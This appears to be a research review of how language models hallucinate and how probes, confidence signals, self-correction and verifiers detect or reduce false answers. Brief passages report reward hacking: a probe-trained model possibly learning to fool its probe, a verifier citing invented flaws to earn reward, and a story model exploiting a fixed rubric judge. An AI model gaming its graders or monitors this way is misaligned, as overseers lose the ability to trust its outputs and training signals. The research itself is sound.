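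These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers boosted the unknown-name feature in the smaller model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refused one about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-name feature led it to invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. Removing the unknown-name feature from the model's weights reduced refusals much more.

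In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. The name Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones, and the model names his sport. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features themselves, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

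The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he hadn't written. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. This might also explain why the models in Fan and colleagues' study guessed more often about obscure real artworks and papers than about invented ones. A real name may be familiar enough to prevent a refusal even if the model doesn't know the requested fact.

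The circuit is probably only part of the explanation. Ferrando and colleagues had to add a signal about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and the Anthropic team also needed unusually strong interventions. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to stop Claude from answering the question about Jordan.

### Familiarity and the reality threshold

The circuit resembles the reality threshold in that a strong enough signal produces a response, even if the signal is strong for the wrong reason. Vivid imagery can make a person report a grating that isn't there, and a familiar name can make Claude answer a question when it doesn't know the answer.

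But the two signals have different functions. The combined signal that Dijkstra's group found in the fusiform gyrus helps people judge whether they saw something or imagined it. The familiarity signal in a language model helps determine whether the model will attempt an answer. It doesn't distinguish a name the user supplied from one the model invented. A closer human comparison would be a quiz contestant who presses the buzzer because the topic is familiar, then can't think of an answer.

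There is also less evidence that the model uses a threshold. In the Anthropic experiments, activating the "known answer" features more strongly had progressively stronger effects, which could reflect either a gradual influence or a cut-off.

The familiarity signal stops some false answers without a user or second program to read it, although De Boer's view of language models gives reason to doubt that it could. It acts on the question, before there is an answer to judge, so it isn't quite a critic. Once Claude has started to name a paper by Karpathy, the signal doesn't check whether the title is right.

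### Probes for invented names and dates

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. For token $i$ with activations $h_i$:

$$p_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

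Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They collected long answers on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label each name or date as supported or unsupported. They trained the probes for their two main models on about 25,000 answers, including short answers to trivia questions.

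They also tested a stronger probe that uses a technique called LoRA to make small adjustments to the language model itself. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and maths results are the most informative, because the probes had no training on either set of questions. They had learned to spot unsupported names and dates, but they could often identify wrong maths solutions too. Farquhar's team had found that a similar probe did worse than semantic entropy, especially on unfamiliar kinds of question. That probe had only 400 training examples from each set of questions, which may explain much of the difference. Probes trained on short answers scored about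 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

Even the best probe makes many mistakes. When the LoRA probe is set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported names and dates in long factual answers, it catches 72% of the unsupported ones. If an answer contains 100 names and dates, 20 of them unsupported, the probe would flag about 14 of the unsupported ones and 8 of the supported ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false.

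Some of these apparent errors may come from the labels. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84%. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of the inserted errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged names and dates.

Unlike semantic entropy, a probe might catch a birthday that the model always gets wrong, because the probe's training labels come from web searches and not from disagreement between answers. But if the model stores the wrong date in the same way as a right one, its activations may contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

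Probes seem to work mostly by using a model's knowledge to judge whether a statement is likely to be true, which makes them closer to a truth check than an origin check. Their success therefore doesn't mean that the model has a special trace of having made something up. Obeso and colleagues had each of five models read text the others had written, and trained a probe on each reader. The AUCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe judged its own model's text. Probes on larger models generally did better, whichever model had written the text.

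Researchers can also read activations before the model answers, as *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) explains. At that stage, a probe can only predict whether the model is likely to make something up. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older Gemma model whose activity before the answer predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73. The feature was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

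Other recent work suggests that probes are fast but imperfect. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), grounded and invented answers formed partly separate clusters in a model's activations, and running the probe took little time compared with generating an answer. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes score lower at locating individual false tokens than at judging a whole response.

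### What models say about their confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. Steyvers and Peters distinguish this stated confidence from implicit confidence, which researchers calculate from token probabilities. They compare measuring implicit confidence to experiments with rats, which can't report their confidence but reveal it by waiting longer for a reward when they are more likely to have made the right choice.

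Studies consistently find that implicit confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Neither kind is necessarily well calibrated. In one test of GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, implicit confidence had an AUC of 0.78 but was higher than the model's accuracy.

Ferrando and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model does and what it reports. They asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a person, film, city or song. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Boosting the known-name or unknown-name feature changed this answer only slightly, although boosting the unknown-name feature had made the model refuse almost every question.

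Training may contribute to this gap, because the people who rate chatbots' answers tend to prefer ones that don't express uncertainty. Steyvers and Peters warn that this can make users trust the answers too much, especially if they don't know the subject well enough to notice mistakes.

In a study that Steyvers and Peters cite, people and language models did the same tasks. Both were overconfident, and their confidence was about equally informative. But similar results can come from different processes. Many researchers think human confidence depends on a separate evaluation of the mental content behind a decision. Steyvers and Peters suggest that a language model may not make such an evaluation unless asked to.

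### Whether models act on the signal

A probe can show that a signal exists without showing that the model uses it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use such a signal, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions. When GPT-4o had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% right, and its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUC 0.90). The researchers then repeated the questions with an option to abstain.

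GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and more often when its confidence had been low the first time. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. At about 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

But it used this information poorly. It correctly answered only 69.1% of the questions it attempted. If it had attempted the same number of questions but picked those with the highest confidence, its accuracy would have been around 94%. This estimate follows from the AUC of 0.90 if the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width. The prompt may partly explain the low accuracy, because it warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all did.

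Kumaran and colleagues also altered Gemma 3 27B's activations. They found a pattern of activations that differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

This is good evidence that the pattern affects abstention, but it is less clear that the pattern represents confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's preference for its best answer and for abstaining. Adding the pattern may therefore have simply increased the model's preference for answering over abstaining.

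Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models analysed, even after accounting for token probabilities, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested the role of stated confidence more directly in Gemma 4 31B by isolating activity related to it but not to token probabilities. Pushing this activity towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. A model's stated confidence may therefore partly reflect how ready it is to commit to an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

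Models don't always follow instructions about when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. With the first wording, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one, so their final results show what the model can do with a favourable prompt.

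### Using probes to change the answers

A developer can also use a probe to block answers. Obeso and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on short factual questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" whenever a token's score was too high. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, the model was right more often when it answered, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant blocking about half of the correct answers.

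Another approach is to train the model itself to use the signal. Steyvers and Peters describe training that rewards a model for accurately conveying its uncertainty to a listener, which made its stated confidence more informative. Obeso and colleagues report anecdotally that some LoRA probes made the model more likely to admit uncertainty, although they had trained the probes only to detect unsupported names and dates.

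In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct itself. One probe found factual claims in the model's answers, and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the software prompted the model to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and training rewarded the model for high scores.

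The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This total has three parts:

- Ten percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims without any help from probes.
- Thirteen came from the retractions and corrections themselves.
- Thirty-five came from inserting these into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

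Most of the improvement therefore depended on a probe that marked where the model should check. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so the ten-point improvement doesn't seem to come from making fewer claims.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's own written judgments. For each false claim, they generated 256 possible retractions or corrections and selected the best one using either the probes or Gemma's written scores from 1 to 10. Selecting with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's written scores left out much of the useful information in its activations about which correction was best.

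A model trained to satisfy a probe might learn to fool the probe instead of telling the truth. To reduce this risk, the researchers calculated the rewards from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, judged that the trained model made fewer false claims. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for training the probes, so this test could miss errors Gemini makes consistently.

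## How well a model checks its own answers

The probes that helped Gemma correct itself had learned from labels that another model looked up on the web. A model that checks its own answers has no such help, so it can succeed only if it is better at judging an answer than at finding one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) divide this generation-verification gap into three kinds:

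- A factual gap is a difference between recalling and recognising. A model may fail to name the capital of Australia but answer "yes" when asked whether it is Canberra.
- A computational gap exists when a solution takes a lot of work to find but little to check, as in a sudoku.
- An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising good writing and being able to produce it.

Researchers can mark answers about facts and calculations as right or wrong, but not answers about taste. Facts have the further advantage that a model can learn one from a few identifiable sentences in its training data.

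### Scoring a checker

A checker that accepts everything looks accurate if most answers are right. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $A$ the share of right answers the checker accepts, and $R$ the share of wrong answers it rejects:

$$\text{score} = (1-\alpha)A + \alpha R - \max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

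Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, 80% of its verdicts are correct, compared with 50% for accepting everything, so it scores 0.30. If a tenth are wrong, 88% of its verdicts are correct, compared with 90% for accepting everything, so it scores −0.02. In that second case, out of 1,000 answers, it catches 70 of the 100 errors but also rejects 90 right answers.

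Such a checker may still be worth running if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, because the score weights the two equally. The highest possible score is 0.50 in the first case but only 0.10 in the second.

When a model checks itself, $\alpha$ is its own error rate. The gap is then the share of its answers that it judges correctly, minus the share that it got right:

$$\text{gap} = (1-\alpha)A + \alpha R - (1-\alpha)$$

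This equals the score above if the model is right at least half the time. As a model improves, it has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake, so it needs a better checker for the errors caught to offset the right answers rejected.

### How models learn and forget facts

To control what models had learned, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, including one that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". They trained two sizes of model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on ten phrasings of each fact. Then they asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

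All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. For part of the training, they judged answers well above chance but almost never produced the right one. More training usually closed this gap, though it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

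The format of the questions probably contributes to this. A model answering a yes-or-no question only has to choose between two answers, but to name "Hoibalbali" it has to get several tokens right in a row. A weak trace of the fact may be enough to answer the question but not to produce the name.

The researchers also changed some facts by training the models on a new answer. The models soon stopped giving the old answer, but they still accepted both answers when asked to verify them. The new training sentences didn't state that the old answer was wrong. News reports often leave this out too. For example, an article about a new chief executive may never mention the previous one. Schnider's psychiatrist made a related mistake when she acted on something that had once been true, although she did not also believe that she was a patient.

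### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

Developers don't reveal how often a fact appears in the training data of their best models, so Davidson and colleagues compared topics that the web covers more or less heavily: closing prices from the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning numbers from the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. They tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families.

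The results followed the same order as the training experiments. The models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts, could verify but not reliably produce somewhat better-known ones, and could do both for recent facts on well-covered topics. The models never fully reached this last stage for lottery numbers. This fits the idea that verifying a fact takes less exposure than producing it, but the researchers had to infer exposure from the topic and the year.

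For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a game's score and Alice is right. If they ask the model about each score separately and the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2%, both 10% and neither 18%.

Asking about both scores helps Alice, but the figures don't show that the model is better in every sense at verifying scores than at producing them. Someone who knew nothing about basketball would get half the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, but would almost never guess an exact score.

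The models also had trouble with facts that change. When asked which song held a certain place in the Billboard chart in a given week, they were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than the song that held that place a week earlier or later. They may have stored both facts without reliably linking each to its date, though they could also have confused neighbouring dates.

Letting the models reason for longer made little difference to how well they produced or verified these facts, but it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

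### Early failures of self-correction

Checking an answer is only useful if the model then improves it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, defined intrinsic self-correction as a model's attempt to correct its answer without outside feedback. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

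| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

Earlier studies reported large gains, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. A right answer was therefore never changed, so accuracy could not fall. When the correct answers were used this way, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%.

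GPT-4's decline in maths is a net loss of only 13 answers out of 200, but GPT-3.5's decline on common-sense questions is too large to dismiss. Huang and colleagues think the request to look for problems itself pushed the model to switch from correct answers to wrong ones, because the wrong options in that test often seemed relevant too.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also fail to correct an error that it is perfectly able to recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in different places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and a prefill makes the model answer 3. In the other, the user's own message contains the 3. Tsui then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

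$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn but only 28% of those in its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%, on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step maths.

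Whether a sum is right doesn't depend on who wrote it, yet the label showing who wrote it affected how these models checked it. The label may not be the only cause, though. An answer in the model's own turn looks finished, and the most likely next token may be the one that ends the turn, while a user's message calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

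Training data may explain why models seldom correct what they have written. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the examples that developers use to train chatbots, and found none in the typical example from ordinary collections. Adding "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, without further training.

The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, most of which the models would not have made themselves. When Tsui presented errors that models had actually made as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Removing the blind spot would therefore fix far fewer real mistakes than the 64.5% figure suggests.

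Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, replicated the effect of the label with a different design. When a model had failed to flag an error planted in its reasoning, they presented the same wrong claim again as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model reject the claim significantly more often. For Llama 3.3 70B on maths, the rejection rate rose from 0% to 87% when the claim appeared as a memory entry. In a check on another model, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the improvement didn't come just from drawing attention to the claim.

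Yet the final answers hardly improved. The models had often reached the right result without mentioning the mistake, so a model that doesn't flag an error may still have avoided it. This makes the blind spot a bigger problem for people who read a model's reasoning to find errors than for people who only need the answer.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, which favors noticing a wrong step and going back. In Tsui's tests, these models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn. In Chen's study, DeepSeek-R1 also rejected every planted claim, regardless of how the claim was labeled.

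This training seems mostly to bring out an ability models already had. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, recovered from 57% of Tsui's planted errors, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91%. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's rate to 90%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that open models often corrected errors planted in their working, even without training in long reasoning. These models may have done better than Tsui's because an error partway through the working leaves a natural opportunity to fix it.

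Separate reviews of finished answers have also become more useful, but how useful depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Such values can be hard to find, but checking them only requires going through the list. On this task, reviewing their answers removed 66% of the models' errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

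On expert-level multiple-choice questions, self-correction changed 10.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.2% to 35.4%. Across the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark, the gain from self-correction was larger where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), although Stav and colleagues used language models to rate how easy each subtask's answers were to check.

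They also didn't test whether the models would have gained as much by using the extra computation for more first attempts. This alternative can work better. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 give nine answers to each maths problem, a majority vote was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% when copies of the model debated.

The latest models also show mixed results. *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether models could tell when errors in a simulation should change a recommendation based on it. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its choices, it corrected 31 errors and introduced 10 new ones. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

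Huang's title is therefore out of date for reasoning that a model can check step by step. Recalling a fact is different because there are often no steps to check. Longer reasoning helped little when Davidson and colleagues asked models about share prices and game scores.

### Attachment to a first answer

A model that sees its earlier answer may become more confident in it without having learned anything new. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it choose again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx".

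Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden from it and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer was on average 21 percentage points too high. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

Gemma stopped favoring the visible answer when the researchers said it came from another model, changing it about as often as a hidden one (33.2% and 31.3%). In an easy task about even numbers, Gemma changed 74.5% of the answers that the researchers had secretly replaced with wrong ones, so it wasn't blindly copying its own answers either.

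Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx 0.63,$$

so it should keep its answer. But with its first answer hidden, Gemma's changes in confidence after contrary advice were on average 2.58 times too large. A drop of that size would leave it at about 37%, and it would switch. Together, the two biases could make a model stubborn when it rereads its answer and too compliant when a user objects, whether or not the answer is right.

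Asking a model how sure it is may not reveal that its answer is wrong, since stated confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that stated confidence was usually a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right, even in reasoning models.

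A model can also overrate longer work that it wrote itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models fix bugs in real software and then rate the fixes. When a fix appeared in a user's turn, the ratings almost perfectly separated fixes that passed the software's tests from fixes that failed (AUC 0.99). When the model rated a fix in the same reply where it had written it, the AUC fell to 0.89, mainly because the model rated bad fixes higher. The bias was weaker for fixes that someone else had written, so it doesn't depend only on where the text appears. Letting models reason more didn't consistently reduce it.

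Telling a model that it had written a fix made little difference, but telling a model that it had chosen a set of story ideas did change its ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ideas. Models had picked the ideas from a shared list, so the wording couldn't reveal which model had chosen them. Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 out of 7, and sets labelled as another model's averaged 4.5, whoever had picked them. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own sets once Chae and colleagues had accounted for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. Labels may matter more for story ideas than for code because story ideas have no right answer.

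### Checking an answer with the same knowledge

Hiding who wrote an answer removes this attachment but doesn't supply missing knowledge. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia and Canberra 0.3, and so answers "Sydney". If it checks the answer using the same probabilities, Sydney will rank first again and the error will pass the check.

A check can do better than the first attempt only if it uses the model's knowledge differently. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this to recognition in people, who may fail to recall a name but know that the one they just said is wrong. A model that rereads "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can assess the question and the complete answer together, which may bring up associations that didn't influence the first attempt.

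They found evidence of such a second evaluation when Gemma 3 27B checked its answers to 7,227 trivia questions. Among its wrong answers, token probabilities didn't predict which ones it would reject (AUC 0.48), but the confidence it had stated earlier did (AUC 0.74). The check therefore drew on something besides those probabilities.

The check was still weak, since Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers as well as 98% of its right ones. It had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, so its generation-verification gap was about 0.06, compared with 0.245 for a perfect checker. A second attempt raised its accuracy to 79.2%.

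Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than at rejecting its own. Its d' was 2.57 for the most plausible of the supplied answers and 1.67 for its own answers. The two sets of errors weren't equally difficult, so this gap isn't clear further evidence of attachment. The researchers' wrong answers included many that Gemma would never have given, while its own errors were answers it had already rated as more likely than the correct ones. The same difficulty may explain why Tsui's models missed most of their natural errors, even when these appeared to come from a user.

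Repeating the check doesn't solve this problem, just as measuring semantic entropy doesn't reveal a wrong birthday that a model gives every time. A different model might know the right date. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that a verifier helps less the more it resembles the generator. The researchers trained three small models from different families using answers the models had built together, without anyone supplying the right ones. Accuracy in maths rose by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the generation-verification gap shrank by 26% to 40%.

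But models from different companies can also share mistakes, perhaps because they are trained on many of the same web pages. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each got more than 90% of the share-price questions right, yet they were wrong on the same questions over twice as often as expected by chance.

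## Separate verifiers and checks against the outside world

A model that answers the same question many times will often be right at least once. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. With thousands of attempts at each maths problem in a set, the model found the right answer to 98% of them, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. Getting closer to 98% takes a verifier that can pick out the right answer when it isn't the most common one.

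### How verifiers learn

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a separate verifier in three steps:

1. They trained a language model briefly on worked solutions, to serve as the generator.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. The researchers labelled a solution as right if it reached the correct final answer.
3. They trained a second model to read a problem and a solution and estimate the probability that the solution was right.

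For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the software chose among them using the verifier's estimates. With enough training problems, this method gave much better results than the generator alone.

The labels count a solution as right even if it contains two mistakes that cancel out. Researchers therefore train process reward models, which judge each step, as well as outcome reward models, which judge only the result. A step-by-step verifier can intervene while the generator is still working. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes a procedure in which the generator proposes one step at a time and tries again if the verifier rejects it. Rejecting a correct step can also do harm. In one worst case, the generator never recovers from the rejection, so the system has to accept a wrong step or answer "I don't know".

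Many newer verifiers are language models that write out their reasons, while older ones gave only a score (*OmniVerifier-C1*, 2026). Others compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a score for a single answer has no fixed scale, so plausible wrong answers often score too high. They had models compare pairs of their own answers in a tournament that matched answers with similar records. This improved accuracy by up to 10% over scoring each answer alone.

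### What an accepted answer is worth

Let $p$ be the generator's accuracy, $t$ the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers, and $f$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Of all the answers, a share $pt$ are right and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore:

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

A verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 20% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier accepts 180 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. On harder questions, where the generator is right 2% of the time, the same verifier accepts 18 of the 20 right answers and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 16% of the accepted answers are right.

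Drawing more answers doesn't raise these percentages. Each new answer has the same chance of being right as the last, and the verifier is just as likely to be fooled by it. Iyengar gives the probability of submitting a right answer after $N$ attempts, if the software picks at random among those the verifier accepts:

$$S_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right], \qquad s = pt+(1-p)f$$

The part in square brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and only this part depends on $N$. The table shows what happens on the harder questions.

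| Attempts | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 29% |
| 100 | 16% | 84% | 0% |

For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, $f$ would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.002.

When questions vary in difficulty, extra attempts make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose half the questions are like the easier ones above and half are like the harder ones. With one attempt per question, most accepted answers are to easier questions, and 53% of all accepted answers are right. With unlimited attempts, the verifier eventually accepts an answer to every question, and the share that are right falls to 42%.

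In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used a small set of tests to verify programs written by models, and a much larger set to find out which of the accepted programs were right. As the number of attempts increased, wrong programs made up a growing share of those accepted. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, models did best with five attempts or fewer, even when computation was free. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

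Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Iyengar found that the tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. These results are compatible because Iyengar measured $f$, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose GPT-4o is right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, and the tests accept every right program. Then about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch, so a developer has to measure $f$ again after changing the generator.

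More attempts can help if the software submits the answer with the highest score, because the best of 64 scores is a stricter standard than a fixed cut-off. Iyengar tested this method with a score that combined many verifiers, and found that its accuracy on one set of maths problems was 86% to 93% with between 4 and 64 attempts. On expert-level science questions it reached only about 43%, which was worse than asking a single language model to accept or reject each answer (46% to 49%).

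### Training a model to check its own work

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge its own mathematical proofs. Without this training, their generator tended to label its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

They first trained a verifier to match experts' scores: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while pointing to flaws that didn't exist, so they trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the flaws were real and justified the score. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier also supplied those ratings.

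The generator then had to write a proof and assess it. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%, so admitting an error received a higher reward than falsely claiming success.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grading. But the results come from a system that began with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times and refined them for up to 16 rounds. The scores don't measure how much the training in self-assessment contributed.

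In a smaller but more informative test, the model revised each proof until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts, and the average quality of its proofs improved substantially. When it used its own scores to choose the best of 32 final proofs, its choices were also much better than average. The verifier that had trained the generator also graded this test, so any errors that both miss would have inflated the results.

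Meituan, a Chinese technology company, describes another approach in its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). When the model stopped improving during training, the developers had it grade its own attempts for a while. They say this sped up learning and improved the model's answers, but their description of the method doesn't quantify the gain. Singh and colleagues trained a single model both to write answers and to compare them in pairs. Its gains from choosing among several answers were 7% to 9% larger than with standard training.

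Self-judgment can also improve work that has no single right answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a frozen copy of a small model compare stories written by the version in training. The copy judged the stories on one criterion at first, and the researchers added another every 100 training steps. Human judges preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the method improved the model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training with a fixed rubric.

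The criteria changed during training to stop the model from exploiting its judge. With a fixed rubric, the reward kept rising while the stories got no better. When the researchers trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, even as the model kept improving on that criterion. The frozen judge was used only during training, like the discriminator in an adversarial network, so it can't reject a bad story or unsafe advice from the finished model.

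### Verifiers that share the generator's mistakes

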